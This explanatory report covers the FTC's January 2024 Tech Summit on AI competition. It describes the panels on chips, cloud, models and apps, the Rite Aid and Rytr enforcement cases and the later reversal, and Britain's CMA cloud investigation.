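# The FTC Tech Summit on AI competition, January 2024

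## What was the FTC Tech Summit on AI?

The FTC Tech Summit on AI was a half-day online conference on competition and consumer protection in artificial intelligence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, held it on Thursday, January 25, 2024, from noon to 4:30 p.m. Eastern time. Anyone could watch the webcast without registering. Twelve outside speakers sat on three panels, which covered the industry from computer chips to consumer apps. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, and Commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya each spoke before one of the panels began. In her ten-minute speech, Khan announced a compulsory study of the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers.

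The FTC's Office of Technology ran the summit. The commissioners had voted to create the office about a year earlier, and its head, chief technologist Stephanie Nguyen, told viewers that it had since taken on a dozen technologists, including a geneticist who knows machine learning and an investigative data journalist. They work with the FTC's lawyers on cases and investigations. Their influence shows in the program, which was organized by layers of the technology, whereas lawyers might have organized it by type of offense. The FTC (2024) has published a 53-page transcript of the full summit.

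### What the FTC can do

Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC two missions, protecting competition and protecting consumers. It bans unfair methods of competition, which include any violation of the Sherman and Clayton antitrust acts, and it bans unfair or deceptive practices. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

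FTC staff gave an example from 1994 in a blog post before the summit. Hayes, a modem maker, had advertised that modems using a rival technique were bombs waiting to go off, and that buyers could protect themselves with a modem containing Hayes's own patented technology. The FTC alleged in its complaint that this was false. A false ad like that cheats buyers and takes sales from honest competitors, so the FTC's consumer protection and competition missions overlap.

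Section 6(b) of the same act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business, practices and relations with other companies. The FTC can do this for a market study, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A company may petition to limit or quash the order, but one that ignores it can owe a penalty for each day of delay. The FTC may publish parts of what it learns, as it did in October 2016 with a report on patent assertion entities, firms that make money by acquiring patents and demanding payment from others who use the inventions.

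Under the premerger notification rules of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to certain large acquisitions must tell the FTC and the Department of Justice before they close the deal, and then wait, generally for 30 days. The minimum size changes every year. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) lists the 2026 minimum as $133.9 million, so a company buying $200 million of another's voting shares would usually have to file first, while one buying $100 million would not. Advance notice matters because stopping a merger is far easier than undoing one. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use, and Nvidia gave up the deal in 2022, before the two companies had combined.

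### From a question down to a chip

When someone asks ChatGPT how to contest a parking fine, the web page or phone app that takes the question is the application, the top layer of what engineers call the AI stack. The application passes the text to a model built by OpenAI. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which together turn the words of a question into a likely answer. OpenAI set those numbers by training the model on data, so the data layer was used mostly before anyone typed a question. Krisha Cerilli, the FTC antitrust lawyer who moderated the second panel, cited public reports of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

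The model also needs computers to run on, usually servers in the data center of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. Specialized chips in the servers do the arithmetic, and most of these are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, told the first panel that one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $30,000. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, described these layers to the same panel, then added the firm that manufactures the chips and the photolithography machines that firm needs. He pointed out that the lower layers have fewer competitors.

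Few companies own every layer. Conrad Kramer, a startup founder on the third panel, listed three ways a small company can get a model for its product. It can pay a model provider for access, train its own if it has the money, time and very specialized staff, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Even with an open-weight model, the startup has to rent a cloud server, because many customers have only a phone, which is too weak to run the model. A competition agency cares about the stack because whoever controls a lower layer has some say over who can compete above it.

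### The FTC's earlier work on AI

Ten months before the summit, on March 22, 2023, the FTC (2023) asked the public to comment on the business practices of cloud providers by June 21. FTC staff wanted to know how far parts of the economy rely on a few providers and whether customers can negotiate their contracts. They also asked which AI products the providers sell and whether those products work only on the seller's own cloud. In their summary of the responses, staff highlighted complaints about software licensing, contracts with a minimum spend, and egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud.

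The agency then held an online roundtable on creative work on October 4, 2023, with authors, voice actors, models and visual artists. According to Inside Global Tech's *FTC Holds Roundtable Discussion on the Creative Economy and Generative AI* (2023), many of them hoped that generative AI would help with their work more than replace it. But they were also worried, saying that developers had trained AI models on their work without asking and that these models could then imitate their style or compete with them for jobs. FTC staff wrote up the discussion that December in the *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023).

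In November 2023, the FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 for a resolution that makes it easier to issue civil investigative demands in AI investigations. These demands resemble subpoenas and can compel documents, testimony and written answers. Unlike a 6(b) study, they are used to investigate possible violations. The resolution lasts ten years and covers products that use AI, claim to use it, or claim to detect it. The commission still decides when the demands are issued.

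In May 2023 the FTC also announced settlements with Amazon and its home-camera company Ring, after alleging that they had trained algorithms on customers' voice recordings and home videos with too little regard for privacy. In the weeks before the summit, it moved to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. By January 2024 the agency had a merger case involving chips, an open inquiry into the cloud and several actions over data. It had much less on AI models, or on the deals between the companies that make them and those that host them.

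### The program and the speakers

Nguyen welcomed viewers at noon, and Khan spoke next. Alex Gaynor, a deputy chief technologist at the FTC, then moderated an hour-long panel on chips and cloud computing. The panelists were Sitaraman, Quinn, Tania Van den Brande and Daven Rauchwerk. Van den Brande, a director of economics at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had led the analysis in Ofcom's study of the cloud market. Rauchwerk had founded a semiconductor company.

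Slaughter spoke at 1:20, before Cerilli's panel on data and models. It had the widest spread of occupations:

- Cory Doctorow, science fiction author and activist, and a paid adviser to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group
- Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist for neural networks at Databricks, which helps companies build models on their own data
- Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization
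- Stephanie Palazzolo, who covers AI for the news site The Information

Bedoya introduced the third panel, on consumer applications, and Andy Hasty of the FTC's privacy division moderated it. Kramer, who had sold an earlier company to Apple, was the only panelist building a product. Atur Desai was deputy chief technologist for law and strategy at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator. Karen Hao was a journalist writing for The Atlantic, and Ben Winters led work on AI and human rights at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The FTC's two bureau directors, Henry Liu for competition and Samuel Levine for consumer protection, closed the day.

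### Who was not there

The twelve speakers came from academia, industry, civil society and government, as the FTC had promised. None worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic, although much of the afternoon was about those companies. The industry speakers were from Databricks and a new startup, along with a former chip company founder and a consultant who helps clients reduce their Amazon bills. Frankle told his panel that he felt like "a bit of a straw man", being "the one in industry, building AI".

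There is a decent defense of this. Companies of that size do not need a webcast to reach a regulator, and the FTC was about to order five companies to answer questions about the partnerships that worried it. Written answers under legal compulsion are more useful than an hour of careful talk from a corporate spokesman. FTC staff's later explanation is less convincing. They wrote that the voices of "everyday Americans" can get lost in technical and legal debate, but the speakers included a Vanderbilt law professor and an economist at a British regulator.

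The choice had a drawback, as one exchange on the first panel showed. Quinn wondered whether Amazon might offer Nvidia better placement in its online shop in return for more chips. "Is it happening? How would I know?" he said. Someone from Amazon could have denied it or pointedly declined to, and either response would have told viewers more than his guess did. Nguyen's welcome also didn't suggest a neutral host, since she described the agency's position as "stacked against deep-pocketed corporate incumbents".

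Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had already made a related complaint about the October roundtable. She wrote that the FTC should hear from many different sources before it publishes a report on the creative economy, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Her objection applies less to the summit, where viewers heard some disagreement. Frankle told the second panel that competition in his business was "incredibly intense", and Quinn thought egress fees were a smaller obstacle than Van den Brande did.

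Several speakers had ties to the FTC, to each other or to large technology companies. Kak had been a senior adviser on AI at the FTC, and Winters was a fellow at her institute, so one small organization had two of the twelve seats. Amazon's cloud business and Google paid Quinn to give them customer feedback. The FTC disclosed all of this in the speakers' biographies, and the payments don't seem to have made Quinn any gentler toward Amazon.

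Gaynor, who moderated the first panel, said that it did not hold "all of the perspectives in the world", and the other moderators, Cerilli and Hasty, gave similar warnings about theirs. The event seems best treated as decent evidence of what a few informed people had seen. Palazzolo, for instance, had spoken to a startup whose whole idea OpenAI had just announced as a feature of its own. The event is also good evidence of what worried the FTC. It cannot show how common a practice is, let alone that a company broke the law, because nobody spoke under oath, produced documents or faced cross-examination. Desai, although a federal official, began by saying that his views were his own and might not be his bureau's.

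### The quote books

In the months after the summit, FTC staff condensed each of the three panels into a "quote book" that sorted the speakers' remarks by theme. The FTC offered the books as a quick way to see the range of views, and staff repeated the moderators' caution that the speakers were "not a representative sample" of the population.

The books are convenient, but readers should check them before quoting. The third, the FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which staff published in April, swaps remarks by at least two speakers. It attributes Kramer's remarks on privacy to Winters, including his question about whether data sits on the user's computer or someone else's. It also attributes Winters's call for laws that ban certain "unconscionable uses of AI" to Kramer. This second error matters more because it attributes an advocate's demand for bans to a startup founder.

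The transcript attributes remarks to the right speakers but gets some names wrong. Gaynor appears as "Gainer", the open chip standard RISC-V as "Risk Five", and Nervana, a chip startup that Intel bought and later shut down, as "Nirvana".

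## What did the FTC's leaders say the law requires of AI companies?

The three commissioners and both bureau directors told companies that existing law applies to AI. Khan said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The Republican commissioners who later opposed her don't dispute this, and hardly anyone else does. It is harder to decide how far a company must answer for what other people do with its product, and the FTC reversed its position on that within two years.

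### Khan's warning and her three principles

Khan began by saying that US Steel, Alcoa, IBM, AT&T and Boeing had each argued that their market power was good for America, and that officials had often agreed. In the 1990s, US officials reportedly threatened the Europeans with sanctions if they blocked Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. She quoted Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, who blamed that merger for turning Boeing into a money-losing company with dangerous quality problems. The example was topical because a panel had blown off a Boeing 737 in flight three weeks earlier, but it is weak evidence about AI. Kirby was an unhappy customer, and one merger of aircraft makers can't show what concentration would do to a different industry.

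Her other, closer comparison was with the internet of the mid-2000s. She said a handful of firms bought or locked out their challengers and settled on business models that took away people's privacy. She wanted the FTC to act on AI before the same thing happened, and she announced the study of AI partnerships as part of that effort.

Khan then gave three principles. First, the FTC would look at how business models drive incentives. Advertising had already rewarded companies for collecting endless data about their users, and model training could give them another reason to do it. Second, the FTC would align liability with "capability and control" by finding the company that drives or enables the lawbreaking and is best placed to stop it. Third, it would design remedies that change the incentives, with clear rules about which data a company may not use.

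Model deletion is the most severe of these remedies. If a company trains a model on illegally collected data and then has to delete only the data, it keeps most of the benefit, because the model's parameters already reflect the data. So the FTC orders it to delete the model too. Levine, the consumer protection director, said the agency had done this in several cases. Khan added that some data was "simply off the table" for training, and pointed to settlements that barred data brokers from using or selling people's sensitive location data.

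Khan used robocalls as her model for liability. In a recent sweep, the FTC had pursued the telemarketers and the companies that hired them, as well as the firms that supplied the leads and the internet phone companies that carried the calls. She also mentioned Walmart, which the FTC had accused of knowingly facilitating fraud through its money transfers. Unlike that accusation, Khan's principle, as she stated it, concerns what a company can do and control and leaves out what the company knows. That omission later became the main legal argument against her approach.

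The FTC posted two versions of Khan's speech that differ, so it matters which one is quoted. In the transcript she names three principles, but an excerpt posted as her remarks has four. The extra one, listed first, concerns "bottlenecks across the AI stack", such as whether firms that control cloud computing or GPUs can impose coercive terms. Khan may have skipped a passage of her script, but someone also edited the excerpt after the summit, since one of its footnotes cites a February 1 press release. The excerpt leaves out her admission that the shape of AI liability "is still an open question", which makes the FTC's position look more settled than it did in the speech viewers heard.

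Liu, the competition director, came closest to addressing bottlenecks at the summit. He said that dominant firms with control over computing power, chips, talent or data could charge excessive prices and impose coercive terms. His examples were the FTC's 2021 complaint that Broadcom had illegally monopolized markets for chips used in television and broadband equipment, and its suit over Nvidia and Arm. He also cited the ban on unfair methods of competition, which the FTC interprets as broader than the older antitrust acts. Under a November 2022 policy statement, the ban can cover powerful firms that oppress small rivals. Liu gave no example of AI conduct that would violate the ban, so companies had little guidance on how it applies to them.

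### The lesson from social media

Slaughter described the history of social media regulation in three acts. In the first, nearly everyone was optimistic, and regulators policed only the most egregious conduct. In the second, during the 2010s, users, whistleblowers and experts raised alarms about privacy, children and politics while regulators tried to catch up. In the third, the present, a few companies are extraordinarily large, journalism is in crisis, and it is uncertain whether anyone can undo the damage. She argued that none of this was inevitable and that "inaction in the face of those developments was a policy choice".

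According to Levine, the FTC reported in 2000 that self-regulation was failing to protect privacy online, and it asked Congress for a law. Less than 18 months later, after a change of administration, it decided that a law would be premature and that industry would make privacy a priority. It asked Congress again in 2012, but by then opposition had hardened. Levine called dropping the first request "a serious error". He may be right, but Congress didn't pass a general privacy law after the second request, so it could easily have ignored the first too.

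Slaughter also argued that honest marketing is good for competition, a narrower point that has held up better than most of what the FTC's leaders said that day. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do takes customers and investment from companies that promise only what they can deliver, so a case over a false claim protects rivals as well as buyers. The old Hayes modem case followed the same logic. Slaughter also worried about AI deals structured to avoid premerger notification.

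### Rite Aid and the black box

Bedoya focused on older software. He said that in January 2024 a traditional algorithm was far more likely than a chatbot to make a critical decision about a person. His only example was the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, including many low-quality ones from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

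Thousands of the matches were wrong. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added one photo to the database, and over the next several months it set off more than 1,000 alerts. The FTC said that 99% of them came from the Los Angeles area. In another case from the complaint, reported by CBS News, the system placed one person in more than 130 stores, over 900 times, in five days. Bedoya described an 11-year-old girl whom an employee stopped and searched after a false match. In another store, employees called the police on a Black customer over an image later described as showing a white woman with blonde hair. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The case was the agency's first Section 5 action over alleged algorithmic bias, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*.

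Bedoya concluded that a company cannot buy a technology, use it on large numbers of customers and then excuse itself by saying the technology was a black box. This is a sound reading of the law, because shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had not told them about, and the test for an unfair practice does not depend on whether the company understood its software. The failures the FTC alleged were also quite ordinary. It said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false alarms afterward, and a company can count false alarms without seeing inside the model.

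Bedoya dated the settlement December 23, 2023, but the FTC announced it on December 19. Khan said the order "bans" Rite Aid from using face recognition, but it was not yet in force. A federal judge entered it on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order banned that use for five years and required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to have third parties do the same. If Rite Aid later used other biometric systems of this kind, it had to notify people it enrolled in a database, and stop using the systems if it couldn't control the risks.

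The order probably changed little at Rite Aid. The company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to the news site The Record, and that fits the FTC's own dates. Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, reported that its last 89 stores had shut by early October 2025, after a second bankruptcy. The case mattered more as a warning to other companies, but a settlement is a weaker warning than a judgment because no court had to decide whether the FTC was right.

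Bedoya ended with two tests of success. The first was that people should control technology, which means knowing when it makes a decision about them, why, and what they can do if it is wrong. The second was that customers should choose a product because it is the best available, not because a very large company put it in front of them on a platform they already use.

### What the consumer applications panel added

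Desai, of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gave the clearest example of a legal duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down has to give the reasons. The bureau had issued two circulars explaining that these must be accurate and specific even when a complex algorithm made the decision. Desai said a lender that can't explain what its model did shouldn't be using that model. This goes further than Bedoya's point about Rite Aid. A pharmacy might satisfy the FTC by testing its system and fixing the errors, but a lender must also be able to explain each refusal.

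Kramer showed how hard that is for a startup choosing a model. He said the best models were for rent and the free ones were slightly worse. He compared models by running the same list of questions through each and checking the answers. He called this "guess and check", because the sellers of closed models don't disclose their training data. A company like his can test how a model behaves in its own product, but has little hope of finding out why it behaves that way. This is a decent argument for Khan's upstream principle, since the developer has information that its customers can't get.

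Language models generate likely words, so they sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Hao, the journalist, said that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google "paper over" this in what they tell the public. OpenAI's website promoted GPT-4's ability to pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer who had relied on the company's technology for research found that it had fabricated everything. She also described a German study in which radiologists checked ChatGPT's plain-language summaries of medical reports. One report described a growing brain tumor, but ChatGPT wrote that the brain did not seem to be damaged.

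The marketing is less clearly illegal than Hao implied. A true claim about an exam can still be deceptive if it leads a reasonable customer to trust the product for legal research. But the FTC would also have to consider the warnings, and Hao mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had cautioned people against being fooled by ChatGPT.

Winters, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), listed nine kinds of harm from generative AI: false information, harassment, opaque data collection, intellectual property, climate change, data security, labor, discrimination and market power. He wanted companies to carry the burden of transparency, with audits and impact assessments, because a consumer could spend half the day investigating a product and still not understand it. Section 5 can address some of these harms, such as broken privacy promises, but it is poorly suited to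 carbon emissions or lost jobs. Winters knew about these limits and thought that Congress needed to legislate. He had said about Rite Aid, in EPIC's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023), that the FTC can "only take it case by case".

### The argument over "AI safety"

Hao most sharply criticized the phrase "AI safety". She read out the definition from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design, but not privacy, security or fairness. She said ordinary people assume "safety" includes all of those, so companies get credit for protections they haven't promised. She also argued that worry about human extinction makes every present harm look small, which helps companies justify releasing products now and fixing them later. Winters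 agreed, and called the focus on existential risk a distraction that keeps legislators from addressing current harms. Kramer was more favorable toward OpenAI's strategy of deploying slowly and responding to what happens.

Nobody on the panel did safety research, so nobody defended it, but part of the answer is in the 2016 paper. Hao summarized it as being about "rogue AI that might lead to existential threats", but its running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. A chatbot that misses a brain tumor is fairly close to the kind of failure they meant, so Hao's two complaints are somewhat at odds. Her point about consumers still holds, because deception law depends on what a reasonable customer understands, but she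 didn't cite an advertisement that used the word.

### The Rytr case and the fear of chilling innovation

In September 2024, eight months after the summit, the FTC applied Khan's upstream principle to Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The case was one of five the agency announced under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of the five concerned deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Only the Rytr case split the commissioners, who voted 3-2 along party lines, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

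Rytr sold a subscription to 43 tools for writing emails, blogs, song lyrics and other text, including one that drafted customer reviews. A user typed in a product and a few keywords, chose a tone, and got up to three drafts. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, so they would almost certainly be false if posted. It accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive, and of an unfair practice likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service that generates reviews.

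The two Republican commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the court held the company responsible. Regulators later used the theory against makers of punch boards, whose only real use was in illegal lotteries. Rytr's tool, by contrast, could help someone write an honest review. Ferguson argued that the seller of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will break the law with it. Without that limit, he argued, the FTC could also go after pencil makers. He added that the FTC had put such a knowledge test into a proposed rule on impersonation scams earlier that year.

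In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) objected that the FTC had not alleged that anyone ever posted a review written by Rytr, and that it had given no weight to the time the tool saves or the ideas a draft might prompt. She suggested that a person reviewing dog shampoo might not think to mention shedding until they saw it in a draft. She also argued that settlements can discourage innovation, because other companies read them and change their behavior even when no judge would have accepted the FTC's legal theory.

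The dissenters had the better legal argument, largely because the majority made no allegation about what Rytr knew. The facts gave them less support. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, more than an honest customer would plausibly write, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the examples seemed "likely to have been fake if used". The FTC could have looked for the posted reviews, or for signs that Rytr had noticed those accounts, and might then have had a case that met Ferguson's own test. The chilling effect is plausible, but neither dissenter named another company that had dropped or delayed a product.

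### What happened to the approach

Levine had told the summit about an FTC that reversed itself after a change of administration, and it soon did so again. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". By then Ferguson was chairman and the commissioners had changed, and on December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. This was the first FTC action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI*.

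The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents. The commissioners found that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, so the ban protected no one and burdened a young industry. Christopher Mufarrige, who held Levine's old job, said that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026). Hogan Lovells told clients to expect the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

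Winters, by then at the Consumer Federation of America, said in its *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* that the decision "puts tech company profits over people". The legislation he had hoped for also looked further off. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the White House had issued an executive order on December 11 aimed at preempting state AI laws.

The reversal was narrower than either side made it sound. The commissioners did not question model deletion or the duty to test a system before using it on customers. They also promised to keep pursuing companies that lie about their AI, and cited the order against DoNotPay, which the FTC had accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI service could do. Ferguson had supported that case from the start. In April 2025, under his chairmanship, the FTC alleged that a company called Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written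 text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. That August it sued Air AI, alleging that the company had misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its products.

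## Where did panelists see weak competition in chips, cloud, data and models?

The panelists saw the weakest competition in chips and cloud computing, the lower layers of the stack, and they disagreed about models. In the FTC transcript, Sitaraman, the Vanderbilt law professor, says that three companies dominated the cloud, while chip design, chip manufacturing and photolithography machines each had a single leader. He didn't name the single leaders, but they are Nvidia, TSMC of Taiwan and ASML of the Netherlands, respectively.

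Sitaraman worried most about companies that own several layers, because they can use their strength in one against rivals in another. If a startup builds an application on a large company's cloud, that company can copy the idea and offer it to millions of existing customers. It can also favor its own product over the startup's, or make customers take that product to get another one they need, which is called tying.

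He gave no examples from AI. Copying may also benefit customers by giving them a useful feature sooner. He answered that people will invent less if a large company can take the reward, which is plausible but hard to measure.

### Why investors avoid chip startups

Rauchwerk, the former chip company founder, described a cycle that keeps newcomers out. A chip startup needs very large orders, and he counted only about five possible customers. One of them could be enough to sustain a startup, since a single data center may need millions of chips. But Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had begun to make their own. Startups have to tell investors that they will compete with the world's largest companies, which may never buy from them. Most investors stay away, so few startups survive, and the cloud companies have even less reason to buy chips from others.

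Rauchwerk said that about 5,000 venture capitalists were investing in AI startups and only 300 in semiconductor startups. These numbers fit his loop but don't prove it, because chips take years and a lot of money to design, and many investors would probably prefer software even if there were hundreds of cloud companies. He acknowledged that some startups had built good chips. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, had several kinds, but he wasn't seeing them at the cloud providers.

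Frankle, the Databricks scientist on the second panel, was more optimistic about the same development. He said cloud companies were building chips and companies with little history in AI were starting to offer impressive ones. Both men can be right, because when Amazon designs its own chip, Nvidia gains a rival but a startup loses its best customer.

Rauchwerk also worried about what he called "innovation surveillance", in which a cloud company that makes its own chips could look at what customers run on them and learn what to build next. He cited no case of this. He feared something similar at Intel, which designs chips and was starting to manufacture them for other companies, because its managers would have a duty to notice a customer's success and compete with it. He wanted the US to have a manufacturer that designs no chips of its own, like TSMC, which has worked with Nvidia since 1998.

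### Who gets Nvidia's chips

Quinn, the cloud cost consultant, said that nobody outside Nvidia and the big clouds knew how those companies decided who got scarce chips. One of his clients, a massive company, couldn't get as many as it wanted. He said the small cloud companies that did get chips all had founders with deep, long-standing ties to Nvidia. That pattern is suspicious, but a supplier might favor people it knows because it trusts them to pay and to run the chips well.

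Even a company that can get chips may not be able to afford them. Quinn cited a recent talk by an Amazon executive, who said that one internal training run had cost $65 million, on servers priced at about a third of a million dollars each. Quinn thought almost no startup could raise that much. But Palazzolo, the reporter on the second panel, said some AI startups raised a lot of money at "really insane prices" while others found no funding.

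Software makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Developers program its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, and rival chips need equally convenient tools before many people will try them. Quinn said that even hobbyists built everything around Nvidia, and he compared using another chip to installing an operating system on a toaster to prove it could be done. He also believed that Amazon wasn't using its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, for its generative AI services at the time, though he inferred this from Amazon's silence about them.

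Rauchwerk credited Nvidia with earning its lead by noticing that researchers were using its gaming chips for machine learning and improving the chips for that purpose. He asked when a company that wins fairly becomes anticompetitive, and nobody on the panel answered. This question makes an antitrust case difficult, since being the best supplier is not illegal.

The FTC's main action on chips, its suit to block Nvidia's merger with Arm, did not address Nvidia's existing position. In the first quote book, FTC staff repeated Khan's argument that both companies had done well separately, with Nvidia still the leading AI chip maker and Arm listed on the stock market. Their success is decent evidence that blocking the merger didn't ruin either company, but it doesn't help customers waiting for Nvidia's H100 chips.

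### What it costs to leave a cloud

Van den Brande, the Ofcom economist, had studied why British customers rarely change cloud providers. She gave three barriers:

- Egress fees make it expensive to move data out, particularly for a customer using several clouds at once.
- Engineers have to rework an application before it can run on another cloud, and connecting applications on different clouds is also difficult.
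- Discounts reward large customers for putting all or most of their business with one provider.

She said that together these make it hard for a small provider to win customers from Amazon or Microsoft and grow large enough to threaten them. A customer might also miss the best AI product because it is on a different cloud.

Quinn thought people misunderstood the fees for moving data out of a cloud. He said they were about equal to the cost of storing the data there for four months. If a company stores 100 terabytes at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, it pays $2,000 a month for storage and would pay about $8,000 to move everything out once. That is a small part of the cost of a move that may take years.

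But suppose a company keeps its data in one cloud, rents GPUs in another, and sends half the data across every month. Each transfer costs about $4,000, or $48,000 a year. The dollar amounts depend on the storage price, but each transfer would cost twice the monthly storage bill at any price. Van den Brande was worried about this kind of use, and about gradual moves in which a company runs both clouds for a while. Quinn himself said that the GPU shortage was driving customers to move huge amounts of data to wherever they could find the chips.

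His main objection was that the fees hardly matter compared with the other obstacles to switching. A new supplier has to pass procurement and security checks, and the customer's engineers have to learn how its systems fail. He said that once a workload is in one cloud, it is basically there to stay. Van den Brande replied that rivals could still compete for the customer's new workloads. Competition for new workloads is a more realistic aim for a regulator than getting established customers to move everything.

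### What the British investigation found

Ofcom had already referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's main competition regulator. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that competition in that market is not working well. In 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%. Amazon and Microsoft had both earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. Less than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

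The CMA agreed with Van den Brande that egress fees and technical barriers harm competition, but disagreed about the discounts because it found that other providers could compete against them profitably.

The switching rate also fits Quinn's account. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* describes how some providers already let departing customers take their data out free, so the charge for a one-time move probably wasn't what kept most customers from switching. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

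The best evidence of harm from integration concerned Microsoft's software pricing, which none of the panelists had raised. Microsoft sells software such as Windows Server and SQL Server to Amazon and Google, whose cloud customers want to use it. The CMA found that the price Microsoft charged Amazon and Google for some products could be higher than the price it charged some of its own cloud customers. This is close to what Sitaraman feared, but it involves ordinary business software, some of it decades old.

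The CMA was more cautious about AI than the panel. It found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud. Few customers, mainly model developers, rented infrastructure built on specialized AI chips, and AI features had only a limited influence on which provider customers chose. The CMA expected demand for this infrastructure and AI's effect on competition to grow.

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in the cloud, which would let the regulator impose rules on them. The board instead relied on voluntary changes by both companies and planned a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). British customers would get at least 180 days to move their data out free, even if they were leaving just one service. The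 companies would charge no more than cost for regular transfers between clouds. They also agreed to link their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's.

If the company with 100 terabytes were British, it would not pay the $8,000 exit charge, and its bill for regular transfers would fall from $48,000 a year to the provider's cost. It would still have to pay engineers to rewrite an application.

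Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the decision sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a small cloud provider, said voluntary commitments from tech giants were difficult to enforce, according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. His objection is weaker for the fees, because Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write the new terms into customers' contracts, than for the engineering work, where the companies have more room to decide what counts as enough.

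Six months later, both companies had cut the fees and begun linking their data centers to rivals' (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA now wanted the companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between clouds. In November 2026 it asked cloud developers for evidence on both issues (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). So the regulator had begun to concentrate on the technical work, which Quinn had thought mattered more than the fees. It also kept open the possibility of a full cloud investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026).

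The CMA separately proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. It wants to examine the licensing terms for rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Stanciuc reported that Microsoft disagreed and said its products were open. The deadline for a final decision is February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

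### Is there real competition in models?

Frankle, of Databricks, saw competition as both a buyer and a seller. Several cloud providers, including some that most people had never heard of, competed for his business, and he had to compete for corporate customers. He complained that policymakers assumed every AI company worked like OpenAI, which charges for access to one very powerful general model. Databricks made its money by helping customers build models, so it could afford to give away its own.

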